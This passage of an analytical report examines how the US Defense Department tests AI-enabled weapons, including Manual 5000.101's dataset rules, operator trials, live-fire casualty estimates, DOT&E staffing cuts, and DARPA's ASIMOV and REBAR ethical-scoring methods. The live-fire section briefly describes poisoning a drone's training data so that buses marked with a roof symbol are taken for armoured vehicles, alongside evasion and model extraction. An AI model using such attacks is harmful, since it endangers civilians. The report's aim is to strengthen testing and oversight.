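The manual applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems regardless of how the department buys them, including classified programmes and missile defence. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because the department considers test procedures for this type the most mature. The small attack drone's recognition model learned this way. The manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types, and DOT&E planned to update it once procedures for testing them matured. In July 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed no changes to the manual.

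The manual may cover only part of a weapon. Suppose the drone's engineers trained its recognition model on labelled images, used trial and reward to teach the drone to dodge gunfire, and added a language model that turns spoken orders into a search area. The manual covers only the recognition model. The other two components still need operational tests under the general instruction, but testers have no special procedures for them. If the language model turns "north of the river" into a search area south of the river, the drone will search the wrong district, however well it recognises tanks.

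The manual's exclusion of large language models is reasonable, since a rule requiring tests that nobody knows how to run would be useless. But the military has already added these models to the Maven Smart System, and this part of military AI is growing quickly.

### The four datasets

The manual requires programmes to keep four sets of data, each with its own purpose.

| Dataset | Purpose | Can the developer see it? |
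|---|---|---|
| Training | fitting the model's parameters | yes |
| Validation | checking how well the model is learning and choosing its settings | yes |
| Test | measuring what the finished model can and can't do | yes |
| Independent test | judging how the model will perform in operations | no |

Developers and testers share the third set so that they measure the model the same way. It may come from the same source as the training images, so a high score on it could mean only that the model does well on familiar scenes.

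The independent test set must not share any item with the other three, and the developer must not see it. It must represent real operations and follow existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses to plan for future wars. It must also account for faulty inputs and include both familiar and new kinds of examples. For the drone, the set might include tanks in the deserts where it trained, tanks in snow, and images from a camera with a cracked lens. The programme manager and the test organisations appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the set.

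Secrecy prevents the contractor from training the model on the test images or choosing the version that happens to score best on them. The rule against shared items, however, still allows near-duplicates. Two photographs of the same truck, taken a second apart, are different items. If one is in the training set and the other is in the independent set, the model is tested on an image almost identical to one it was trained on. It would be safer to separate the sets by place and date, so that no truck, village or day appears in both.

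Secrecy also doesn't prevent a model from passing by luck after repeated attempts. A drone that misidentifies exactly one civilian vehicle in 1,000 should fail the test, but it has a 5 per cent chance of getting through the 2,995 images without a mistake. If the contractor retrains the model every week without improving it, and testers try each version on fresh images, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). Testers could divide the permitted 5 per cent risk among the 20 attempts, but each version would then have to get through nearly 6,000 images without a mistake. The manual provides for the independent set to grow over time but has no rule about repeated attempts.

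### Deciding whether the test data are adequate

Test organisations must also define what makes a test adequate. One measure the manual gives as an example is the diversity of the test data, meaning how much they differ from the training data. Another is how well the test data match the operating environment, including whether they contain the same combinations of features.

A test set can include every condition and still miss an important combination of two. Suppose testers have 3,000 images, and the army expects to use the drone in a valley with the following mix of scenes.

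| Scene | Share of expected sightings | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Open field, clear weather | 30% | 1,500 |
| Open field, fog | 20% | 750 |
| Village, clear weather | 20% | 750 |
| Village, fog | 30% | 0 |

The test set contains no foggy villages, which account for 30 per cent of the expected sightings, so even a perfect score would give testers no direct evidence about those sightings. The set would still satisfy a simple checklist, because it contains both fog and villages.

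The two measures can also conflict. Images of tanks in deep snow differ greatly from a desert training set, but they are a poor match for a war in another desert. Testers therefore need one group of images to estimate the error rate in the expected environment and another to see how the model performs in unexpected conditions. An average across both groups would not accurately describe performance in either case.

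The manual sets no minimum for either measure. Both also depend on someone naming the right features, so neither would reveal that a model responds to churned mud if nobody has recorded mud as a feature.

### Testing the model inside the weapon

A model's scores can change from those in the laboratory once engineers install the model in a weapon. A small drone can't carry the powerful computers that trained its model, so engineers often compress the model, for example by rounding each parameter to one of 256 values. Rounding might raise a truck's score from 0.79 to 0.81, above the 0.8 threshold, and the system would then report the truck as a target. The manual requires testers to consider such effects and to evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and its users.

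The manual also tells testers to account for chance in training. Because the parameters start out random, a contractor who repeats the training with the same images may deliver a drone with different weaknesses.

Testers must also evaluate the consequences of errors, because the same mistake can be harmless in one weapon and fatal in another. A drone that mistakes a combine harvester for a tank will kill the farmer if it attacks without approval, but if it only reports vehicles to a headquarters, someone may notice the mistake.

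The manual is much stricter than the guidebooks about access. The programme manager "must" ensure that test organisations can get the training data and the model's technical specifications. Contractors have refused such requests in the past, so this is probably the manual's most useful rule for anyone checking an ethical requirement. The manual doesn't bind contractors directly, so the manager still has to negotiate access in the contract.

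### Where the ethical principles enter

Paragraph 3.3 of the manual lists the five principles among the factors testers will consider when judging operational effectiveness and suitability. Paragraph 4.1 requires the test and evaluation master plan to "document and demonstrate" alignment with the principles in the context of the mission. Both refer readers to the Responsible AI Toolkit for details.

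This gives ethics a place in the findings that officials read before they decide on full-rate production. If soldiers can't reliably stop the drone, testers can report that it is unsuitable, just as they would if its batteries kept failing. But effectiveness is an overall judgement, and the manual doesn't specify how much weight a principle carries. A drone that finds nearly every tank could therefore be rated effective despite a poor result on one principle.

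The requirement for the test plan is also easier to meet than it sounds, because programmes write the plan before most of the tests. At first, they can demonstrate alignment only through documents and statements of intent.

The manual's glossary rewords some of the principles. The department's 2020 "equitable" principle requires deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias, but the glossary defines "equitable" as AI that is fair and operates "in an unbiased manner". This is a stronger requirement, which testers can check by comparing error rates. The glossary also applies "appropriate levels of judgment and care" to both AI capabilities and personnel. That may be loose drafting, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that legal and moral duties belong to people.

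The manual never mentions civilians. Its examples of system safety concern harm to "users, equipment, or other systems", which do not include bystanders. These are only examples, so testers can still assess harm to bystanders, but the programme has to add it to the plan.

### The Responsible AI Toolkit

The toolkit is a website where project teams assess their own AI. The CDAO built it partly on worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. Those worksheets contain questions about whether a team has defined the task and a baseline for comparison, named the person accountable for the system, assessed who could be harmed and how badly, and planned how to roll the system back after an error.

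In CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, the assessment has six stages, with initials that spell SHIELD. A team working on the drone might go through them as follows:

1. Set foundations. The team identifies the laws, policies and principles that apply, and writes "statements of concern" such as "the model may report farm machinery as armoured vehicles".
2. Hone operationalizations. It turns each concern into something measurable, such as the error rate on tractors.
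3. Improve and innovate. It tries to reduce the risk, perhaps by adding pictures of tractors to the training data.
4. Evaluate status. It checks whether the change worked.
5. Log for traceability. It records what it did and why.
6. Detect via continuous monitoring. It watches for new problems in use.

Each question is labelled with the people best placed to answer it, so a programme manager doesn't have to guess at technical details. Teams can hide questions that don't apply to them. The toolkit also links to more than 70 tools for finding or reducing risks, most of them open-source products that the CDAO doesn't endorse. CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024) gives examples of tools and documents for such work, including lists of common failures, impact assessments and analyses of possible harms.

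These stages would help a conscientious team, especially the second, in which the team turns a vague principle into a number. But the team chooses that number and then assesses its own work. Operational testing is supposed to be independent of the people who want the weapon approved, yet the manual refers independent testers to a self-assessment tool for the details of the ethical principles. Testers can use the tool's questions as a starting point, but they shouldn't accept the team's answers as evidence without checking them.

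The toolkit appears to be still in use under another name. Johnson (2025), then the department's chief of Responsible AI, described a "rapid deployment" version that displays only the most essential questions. The website was titled CDAO's *Responsible AI (RAI) Toolkit* in February 2026 and CDAO's *AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit* by August, though the manual still uses the old name. The website's new description keeps the ethical principles and the promise of continuous updates, but it no longer lists "ethical considerations" among the risks that teams should address.

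The department moved the CDAO, the toolkit's owner, into the research and engineering office in 2025, and some analysts feared that this would bury the CDAO's work. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move let the CDAO work faster. Since the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in the autumn, it has been unclear who will keep the toolkit up to date.

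### What would count as failing a principle

Neither the manual nor the toolkit's published overview contains a pass mark for any of the five principles. In 2023, DOT&E's chief AI officer listed new measures of ethical performance as a research priority, but the 2024 manual doesn't include them. The table lists invented results that might count as failures for the drone, and the decision someone would have to make before treating each one as a failure.

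| Principle | Possible failure | Decision needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | operators approve 12 of 20 planted false targets | how many wrong approvals are acceptable |
| Equitable | the drone misidentifies civilian vehicles three times as often in one region as in another | how large a difference is unfair |
| Traceable | the contractor can't show where a tenth of the training images came from | how much of the record may be missing |
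| Reliable | the drone meets its error limit in clear weather but not in fog | whether its defined uses include fog |
| Governable | the drone ignores one stop order in 50 | how often it may fail to stop |

Some of these results would alarm almost any evaluator, even without a written limit, but smaller failures are harder to judge. If "unbiased" means that error rates must be exactly equal everywhere, almost every model will fail, because measured rates nearly always differ slightly. Someone has to set a tolerance, which determines how much testing the programme needs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between one error in 1,000 and three in 1,000, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers need about 7,800 independent images from each region. A test with 500 images from each would probably find no significant difference, and a careless report might present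 this as evidence of fairness.

Under the current manual, no test result automatically fails a weapon on ethical grounds. A programme that wants a firm limit should set it before testing begins, when nobody knows whether the drone will stay within it.

### Testing operators and the weapon together

The manual covers users in more detail than ethical principles. Testers must evaluate how easy the system is to use, how quickly it responds, whether users can predict and interpret its actions, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. The predictions must include cases where the system performs outside its expected range.

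In the manual's list of human-machine measures, "workload" means how much work the system can handle, not how hard the operator is working. An earlier paragraph does call for "cognitive and physiological assessments" of operators. For these, testers might measure heart rate or use a questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, in which people rate the mental demand and time pressure of a task.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that illustrates why such tests matter. They gave students a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. One group had a computer aid that pointed out when a gauge needed attention and was usually right, while the other group had no aid. When the aid missed a gauge that needed attention, students with the aid responded correctly only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent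 for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation in about 65 per cent of cases, although the gauges contradicted it.

The percentages come from students in a laboratory and don't apply to drone crews in a war, but a drone test can use the same design, which compares the same task with and without the aid. Without that comparison, a tester who saw the 59 per cent might have blamed the students or the gauges. The manual's list of human-machine measures doesn't include a comparison with people working unaided, so a test plan for the drone ought to add one.

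A similar experiment could test whether operators can supervise several drones. Suppose 24 soldiers each complete two simulated missions, one with a single drone and one with four. Half start with one drone and half with four, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. Each mission contains ten planted faults, such as a drone turning towards a marked hospital. The soldiers stop 228 of 240 faults in time with one drone (95 per cent) and 192 with four (80 per cent).

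The 240 faults provide less information than 240 independent faults would, because faults faced by the same soldier tend to have similar outcomes. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the usual correction divides the sample by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8, which leaves the equivalent of about 86 independent faults. The margin of error around the 80 per cent then grows from about five percentage points to more than eight. Testing more soldiers would narrow this margin much more efficiently than giving each soldier more faults. More faults per soldier would also make the test less realistic, since people who meet a fault every few minutes stay alert for the next one.

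Testers can measure predictability by pausing the simulation and asking soldiers what the drone will do next. If it can report a target, keep searching or return home, random guesses would be right about a third of the time. Soldiers who are right 90 per cent of the time in clear weather but 40 per cent in fog don't understand the drone well enough to supervise it in fog.

The manual also calls for testers to look for "the existence of confidence" between the user and the system. High confidence is a bad sign when it is unwarranted, as the experiment with the gauges showed. It would be more useful to test whether operators trust the drone more when it is right than when it is wrong. Testers could ask operators to rate their confidence in each target before telling them whether it is real, and then compare the ratings for real and false targets.

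### Live-fire tests and harm to bystanders

The manual covers live-fire testing separately in paragraph 3.4, which doesn't mention the ethical principles. The paragraph requires tests to include attacks on the AI, such as data poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the model's training data, and evasion, in which an enemy disguises objects so that the model misidentifies them. An enemy may also query the model to learn how it behaves, or extract information from it.

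These tests mainly assess whether the weapon survives and works, but such attacks can also endanger civilians. For example, an enemy might poison the drone's training data so that it reports any vehicle with a certain roof marking as armoured, then paint that marking on buses. The resulting deaths would turn people against the army that flew the drone. Testers should therefore check whether an attack can make the drone mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one, as well as whether it can hide a tank.

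*DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024), which took effect on the same day, sets out the Department of Defense's detailed rules for measuring a weapon's lethality. It requires programmes to plan how they will evaluate collateral damage and to include it in their reports, so harm to people who are not targets is within the scope of live-fire testing. However, the manual doesn't define collateral damage or set a scale for it, and it uses the word "civilian" only in passages about radio frequencies.

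The rules for the weapon's own users are much more exact. Testers must report the number, type and severity of users' injuries on the abbreviated injury scale, which grades the threat to life from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). The operator of a small drone may be several kilometres from the explosion, so the most precise measure of casualties barely applies to small drones. The manual does not prohibit testers from using the same scale for bystanders.

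Live-fire testing already provides much of the data they would need. In an arena test, testers set off a warhead inside a ring of panels and record the fragments that hit them. Suppose the drone's warhead throws out 2,000 dangerous fragments, evenly in all directions. A person presents an area of about 0.5 square metres, so the expected number of fragments that hit someone at a distance of r metres is:

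2,000 × 0.5 / (4πr²)

At 20 metres this gives 0.2, or about an 18 per cent chance of at least one hit. At 60 metres it gives 0.022, or about a 2 per cent chance. If 20 people stand in the open 60 metres from the target, the chance that a fragment hits at least one of them is about 36 per cent. Real warheads don't throw fragments evenly, and fragments slow down as they travel, so testers would replace these assumptions with the measured pattern.

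An estimate like this assumes that the drone attacks the right vehicle. Live-fire tests measure what happens when the warhead explodes, while other tests measure how often the drone picks the wrong target. Estimating the total danger to civilians requires combining the two. The AI manual's rule on the consequences of errors gives testers a good reason to do this, though it doesn't give the calculation.

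### The test office after the 2025 cuts

All these procedures need people who can judge whether a programme has followed them well. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of DOT&E on 27 May 2025. DOT&E's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173, according to GAO figures in a letter from lawmakers that Senator Warren's office (2026) published. The number of programmes per civilian post therefore rose from about two to nearly six. The budget reduction was almost 80 per cent, according to the letter, more than the two-thirds cut in the 2026 budget request.

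The order also ended support from contractors at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the department's raw test data. Staff told GAO that they had trouble overseeing programmes for about two months because they couldn't access the data. Some also had to take on programmes in unfamiliar areas of warfare. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (June 2026) quoted GAO's finding that the staff reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" the office can provide.

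A programme that leaves the oversight list must still follow the AI manual, but DOT&E no longer reviews and approves its test plans. The armed services' test agencies carry out the tests. They are independent of the programme office but belong to the service that wants the weapon. Cheap drones that the military buys quickly are especially likely to go without central review. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 projects on the "middle tier" pathway, which fields weapons sooner by skipping some of the usual steps. Congress had given DOT&E $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of these projects.

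The main arguments for the cuts are cost and duplication. Hegseth told the office to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law, and in his memorandum he predicted savings of more than $300 million a year. The services already have test teams, and a second layer of review can delay a weapon that troops need. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, which supports part of this case. GAO also found that several factors had shortened the oversight list, so the staff cuts don't explain all of the reduction.

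The critics' best argument is that nobody has shown the cut functions were redundant. Lawmakers wrote that by May 2026 the department had given them no analysis to justify the reorganisation, and they asked where the savings estimate came from. GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". The losses are also harder to measure than the savings, because if a missed defect leads a drone to kill civilians two years later, it will be hard to prove that a larger test office would have found it.

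A few months before the cuts took effect, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, had called for a technically grounded framework for AI across the armed forces. It argued that no one part of the military is solely responsible for making AI safe and effective. This could support leaving more of the work to the services, but someone would still need to keep the framework consistent across them. Otherwise, the army and the navy may define "equitable" differently for their drones.

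The department could reduce duplication without losing much when tests have clear pass marks, because a service agency can count errors as well as DOT&E can. But the ethical principles have no pass marks, so evaluating them depends heavily on experienced people who are willing to challenge a programme. The reorganisation removed the senior civilian posts that GAO found had put DOT&E on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapons programmes.

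Outsiders can also see less of the results now. DOT&E used to publish annual reports on major weapons, but it has taken them all off its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Those reports would have been the obvious place to learn whether testers had ever found a weapon to fall short of an ethical principle.

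## DARPA's ASIMOV program: scoring ethical difficulty and readiness in simulation

The Pentagon has no official way to measure how well a weapon meets its five AI ethical principles. In January 2024 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, started the ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) to find out whether such measures are possible. The programme's teams, which don't build weapons, write software that generates large numbers of simulated missions, rates how ethically difficult each mission is, and scores how a weapon behaves in it.

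This approach keeps scenario-based testing but removes its worst practical limit, the small number of trials. A computer cluster running 1,000 ten-minute flights at a time, day and night, could finish the 13 million trials needed to test the small attack drone's limit on civilian vehicles in about three months. But more trials don't make the simulation more realistic or show what the drone should have done when people disagree about a strike.

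### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's call for bids, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), set out two 12-month phases. In the first, teams would break the principles down into measurable parts and show that scoring them was feasible. In the second, which was optional, teams would cut the number of measurements, compare their simulated sensor data with real data, and add harder missions, such as ones in which the enemy commits perfidy (for example, by pretending to surrender and then attacking).

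DARPA compares its plan to the US National Electrical Code, a large collection of safety rules from which an electrician takes the ones that apply to a particular building. In the programme, a "reference" is a set of ethical tests for autonomous weapons and corresponds to the rules for one type of building. An "instance" is a mission, such as finding armoured vehicles near a village, and an "approach" is the software that attempts it. The reference has to rate both the mission and the software, because a drone that does well over an empty desert may do badly near a village.

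The "military operational values" in the programme's name are the principles, standards or qualities that guide military personnel during operations. DARPA treats adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of them, and names the law of war and the rules of engagement as further constraints. A weapon can follow its commander's intent exactly and still do wrong if that intent is unlawful, so a good benchmark has to score legality separately from adherence to intent.

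In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, the RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). Saab is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. UNSW is working with Arizona State University on a project titled "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems", according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*. The sums are small by military standards. Kitware received $3.9 million, and The New Republic reports that DARPA requested $5 million for the programme in 2024 and $22 million for 2025.

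### From a principle to something countable

Nobody can directly measure how "responsible" a drone is, so each team breaks the principle into parts. In DARPA's scheme, a principle has key attributes, each attribute has behaviours that express it, and each behaviour has observables, which software can record during a simulated mission. For example, "responsible" has the attribute "exercise care", and the matching behaviour is that the operators and the weapon take the care the situation calls for.

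DARPA sorts its suggested observables into three groups. The right-hand column applies them to the drone.

| Group | DARPA's examples | What testers might record for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Target sensing | search, detection, identification | whether it found the tank and the bus beside it |
| Context reasoning | clutter, people nearby, no-strike lists | its estimate of the distance between them |
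| Engagement reasoning | rules of engagement, proportional force, ability to disengage | whether it attacked, held back or asked its operator |

The principles "equitable" and "traceable" don't fit this scheme, because DARPA's sample behaviours for them concern what the developers did rather than what the weapon does. A readiness level for either one therefore has to come mostly from records of the development process.

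DARPA's table of examples also lists the ability to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system under "reliable", whereas the Defense Department's 2020 text and Manual 5000.101 both put it under "governable". If a drone recognised vehicles almost perfectly but ignored one stop order in ten, the fault would lower its reliability score under DARPA's table but count against governability under the manual. The table contains only examples, and teams are free to depart from it. But DARPA wants the programme to create a common language for testers, and two teams that both reported "governable, level 8" could mean different things.

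### Reading the steps between seeing and acting

If the drone flies over a tank parked beside a bus and doesn't attack, it may have detected the bus and held back, or it may have missed the tank. The outcome is the same either way, but the drone is safe to use near buses only if it held back because of the bus.

DARPA's answer is the "test port", a connection through which testers read the information the software uses to reach a decision. For the drone, a port might supply the list of detected objects, the confidence score for each, and the calculated distance from the tank to the nearest person. DARPA expects that testers may one day sort ethical decisions into true and false positives and negatives, as engineers already do with recognition errors. A strike on a tank beside an undetected bus would then count as an ethical error even if the bus was undamaged.

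Test ports also let testers separate recognition errors from decision errors. *REBAR*, a paper from Kitware and its partners, describes a simulator that can replace the drone's image recognition with a perfect list of what is in view. If the drone attacks beside the bus only when it uses its own recognition, the recognition model is probably at fault. If it also attacks when given the perfect list, the fault lies in its decision rules.

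All this requires access that contractors have often refused to give testers. DARPA has avoided the problem for now by requiring teams to use software that is open to inspection. Ports are also less useful for a weapon in which one neural network turns camera images directly into steering and firing commands. Such a network may never calculate the distance to the nearest person, so there would be no distance for a port to read.

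### Three measures of a good benchmark

DARPA set three measures for the benchmarks themselves.

| Measure | Meaning | DARPA's example | First-phase target | Second-phase target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | share of missions that the benchmark can score | 800 of 1,000, or 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | share of similar missions that get the same score | 30 of 50, or 60% | 68% | 95% |
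| Compactness | how far the team can cut the number of inputs | from 100 to 40, or 2.5 | none | undecided |

A benchmark could do well on all three and still score ethics wrongly. For example, it could give a weapon level 9 whenever the weapon is at least 90 per cent sure that its target is military, no matter who is nearby. This benchmark can score every mission in which the weapon picks a target, and small changes in the scene rarely alter its score. It needs one input instead of 100, so its compactness is 100. Yet it would give a drone level 9 both for attacking a tank in an empty desert and for attacking the same tank beside a school bus.

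DARPA's definitions allow this. A mission counts towards coverage if the benchmark measures it "correctly, or without outputting an error", so a mission with an absurd score could still count. The table of targets describes repeatability as how often the benchmark returns the correct level, but the example of 30 in 50 counts how often it returns the same level. The imaginary benchmark would fail if testers required correct levels, but they would first have to know the correct level for each mission, so the test oracle problem moves from the weapon to the benchmark. DARPA planned for a panel on ethical, legal and societal implications to review the scores, so the panel's opinion would serve as the oracle.

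High repeatability isn't always good, either. Moving the bus from 60 metres away to 15 barely changes the scene but puts the passengers in much more danger, so the score should change too. Teams therefore need to test repeatability on variations that make no ethical difference, such as moving the bus from 600 metres to 650. *REBAR* calls such groups of missions "equi-ethical", but somebody still has to decide which missions belong in the same group.

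Cutting inputs carries a different risk, because the missions that drop out of coverage could easily be the rare and difficult ones. If one mission in 1,000 includes a soldier waving a white flag, a team could stop recording whether the weapon recognises surrender and lose only 0.1 percentage points of coverage. DARPA lets the compact version keep just 90 per cent of the coverage from the first phase. A team that had only just met the 80 per cent target could therefore fall to 72 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the second-phase target of 95 per cent. Teams could avoid losing the rare and difficult missions by weighting each mission by the harm at stake.

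### A convoy beside a hospital

The programme's central idea is the autonomy readiness level, which DARPA modelled on technology readiness levels, a scale from the 1970s that engineers use to rate how mature a technology is. DARPA left each team to decide how many autonomy readiness levels to define and what each one means.

In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues present a scale from the Lockheed Martin team. In their example, an uncrewed aircraft follows a fixed route and may attack soldiers, tanks and small convoys, but only inside marked kill zones. It finds an enemy convoy in the second zone. A hospital is close by to the west, an apartment building that may be full of people is to the north, and a lone taxi is parked directly to the south.

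Their tool for judging the attack is an "ethics knowledge graph", a branching diagram of claims and evidence. (It is a form of assurance case, a structured argument that a system has some property.) The top claim is that the weapon acts ethically. Nobody can prove this directly, so the graph splits it into five claims, one for each principle, and keeps splitting until it reaches claims that observations can prove. One branch for the convoy might run as follows, with the lower steps invented:

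1. The weapon acts ethically.
2. It acts responsibly.
3. It takes care to limit harm to civilians.
4. It chooses the weapon and the moment that endanger the fewest civilians and still stop the convoy.
5. The simulator's records show the munition it chose, the radius of its effects, and the distances to the hospital, the apartments and the taxi.

Each principle then gets a number and sometimes a letter. The number measures legal compliance. A 0 means the proposed use is illegal, a 1 means it just meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mark percentage improvements on that minimum. The letter records ethical abilities beyond what the law requires. "A", for example, stands for double intention, the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle that soldiers must actively try to reduce civilian deaths and accept some risk to themselves in doing so.

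Arkin and colleagues give no score for the convoy. Suppose that the hospital is 150 metres from it, the apartments 120 metres and the taxi 60 metres. The aircraft has three options:

| Option | Civilians in danger | Possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a large bomb now, dangerous to 200 m | hospital, apartments, taxi | 0, if the lawyer finds the harm excessive |
| Fire a small missile now, dangerous to 80 m | taxi | 1, if the lawyer finds the strike lawful |
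| Follow the convoy and fire the small missile once it is clear of all three | none known | 2 or more, with an A |

The third option earns the A for accepting the risk that the convoy will leave the kill zone or shoot down the waiting aircraft.

The scale usefully scores compliance with the law separately from everything else, so an aircraft can't make up for an unlawful strike with honourable conduct elsewhere, as it could on a single scale. A legal score of 0 stays the same regardless of the letters that follow it.

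However, the lawyer has already made the hardest judgement before the scoring begins. The choice between 0 and 1 depends on whether the danger to the taxi's driver is excessive, and the graph only records the lawyer's answer. Arkin and colleagues also don't specify what the percentage improvements measure. If the lawful minimum allowed for five expected civilian deaths and the aircraft's choice reduced them to two, that would be a 60 per cent improvement, but the paper has no rule for turning 60 per cent into a level. The paper also defines the letter "C" inconsistently. It stands for *jus ad bellum*, the justice of going to war, which an aircraft could do little about, but the text describes the long-term effect on the population after a war.

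The final level depends on the mission's difficulty, the weapon's ethical capability and its behaviour in simulation. Evaluators rate capability from documents such as design and test records before running any missions. Arkin and colleagues don't publish the formula that combines the three, so it isn't clear how far a high capability rating could offset bad behaviour. Averaging scores across versions of a mission would be dangerous because it could hide an unlawful strike. If the aircraft scored 2 in 99 versions and 0 in the one where it struck unlawfully, its average would still be 1.98.

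### REBAR's score out of 100

Kitware's team has published the most complete scoring method, a framework called the Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness (REBAR). MySetAside's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values* lists an award for an "ethical benchmark for autonomy readiness" under the ASIMOV announcement, which links REBAR to the programme.

The user describes a mission in ordinary English, with ranges in brackets, such as one or two vehicles 20 to 40 metres away. A large language model turns the description into a specification for the simulator. Other software varies the settings and can produce tens of thousands of versions of the mission. A solver places the objects so that none overlap. The drone's software flies the drone through each version while the simulator records what the software detects and does. For its demonstration, the team broke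 the five principles down into 43 key attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables.

Each observable has a table that converts conditions into a difficulty score between 0 and 100. In the sample table for detecting vehicles, no rain scores 10 and the heaviest rain scores 100, with similar scales for fog, altitude and time of day. The whole mission gets the score of its *easiest* condition. A flight with a little rain (20), more fog (30) and a high altitude (about 50) therefore has a difficulty of 20.

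The reasoning is that a successful trial should certify the drone only up to the least demanding condition it faced. This is suitably cautious when the drone passes, but it makes the difficulty label misleading. A flight in the thickest fog, at 6,000 metres and eight hours from solar noon, has a difficulty of only 10 if it isn't raining. A tester who sees a failure at level 10 might conclude that the drone can't manage easy missions, even though it failed in thick fog.

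The sample table also measures how hard it is to see a vehicle. Deciding whether to attack a tank beside a crowd in bright sunshine would score 10, although most people would find that a harder ethical decision than whether to attack one in an empty, foggy desert. Testers can write separate tables for observables that concern bystanders, and the team varied the number of civilians and their distance in its experiments. Users can also adjust the tables to fit the tests to their own missions, but two drones' scores are comparable only if both were tested with the same tables.

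When the drone succeeds at an observable, its score is the mission's difficulty for that observable, give or take a few points of partial credit. When it fails, it gets no score at all, and the calculation skips that item. The score one level up is the lowest among the successes. A separate figure, which *REBAR* calls confidence, is the share of items that the drone passed. Here are two drones, using the numbers from the paper's own example but with invented tasks:

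| Observable | Difficulty | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the bus beside the tank | 30 | pass | fail |
| Detects the tank | 80 | pass | pass |
| Stays inside its permitted area | 50 | pass | pass |
| Score | | 30 | 50 |
| Confidence | | 100% | 67% |

Drone B scores higher because it failed the item involving the bus. In *REBAR*'s example, a single agent passes every item in one run and fails the easiest in the next, which raises its average score from 30 to 40 and lowers its confidence to 83 per cent. *REBAR* defends the method by saying that it tracks successes and failures independently. That works if everyone reads both figures, but an official who sorted drones by score would put Drone B first. It would be safer to withhold the score whenever a drone fails an item that officials have marked as essential.

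The printed formula would make matters worse because it divides the number of successful items by the number of items directly below in the hierarchy. Detecting the bus and detecting the tank belong to one behaviour, so although Drone B missed the bus, that behaviour still has a score because it found the tank. Two levels above the observables, the formula would therefore count both of Drone B's behaviours as successes and give a confidence of 100 per cent. Counting all three observables, as in the worked example, is clearly the better method and gives two thirds.

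"Confidence" in this sense is only a pass rate. A drone that passes its only trial has a confidence of 100 per cent, even though one trial provides almost no evidence of its reliability. The team tested 215 configurations at 12 levels of difficulty, or about 18 per level on average. Even 18 passes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 15 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

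The demonstration still revealed a problem with its test subject, a simple quadrotor that searched an area for assets such as a mobile radar and reported them. The drone was good at recognising civilians, enemies and other objects, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets that had civilians nearby, even in missions of low difficulty. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this because the drone recognised the civilians correctly. *REBAR* concludes that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be.

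A quick look at the drone's rules might have revealed the same thing. The drone engaged a target when its detection confidence was high enough, it had seen the object from several angles, and the label stayed the same from frame to frame. None of these conditions concerns people near the target. Running many simulations should be more useful for software whose rules nobody can read, but the team hasn't yet published a test on such software.

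*REBAR* lists two other limits. Breaking down the principles takes a lot of work from people who understand both robotics and the mission. Some properties also don't show up in simulation, such as whether a physical kill switch works, so a drone could score well on "governable" even if nobody had tested its kill switch.

### Combining ethical measures automatically

A simulator that runs thousands of missions needs a way to weigh ethical measures against each other, and no commander has time to do this for each run. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) describes how to calculate the weights from the simulation's own results. The paper comes from UNSW and was partly funded by the US Defense Department, so it is probably a product of ASIMOV. People use their judgement before the simulation, when they design the measures,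 and after it, when a commander picks from a few options.

The method starts with the variance of each measure, which is how widely its scores spread across many simulated situations. For each option *m* and measure *r*, it calculates that option's share of the measure's total variance:

p(m, r) = variance(m, r) / sum of the variances of r over all options

It then calculates the entropy of these shares, which is a standard measure of how evenly something is spread:

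E(r) = −Σ p(m, r) × ln p(m, r)

The weight of a measure is its entropy divided by the total entropy of all the measures. The paper applies this weighting to two scenarios in which an army might use an autonomous weapon. The two measures are force protection and proportionality.

| | Force protection | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Average in scenario 1 | 15 | 4 |
| Average in scenario 2 | 8 | 10 |
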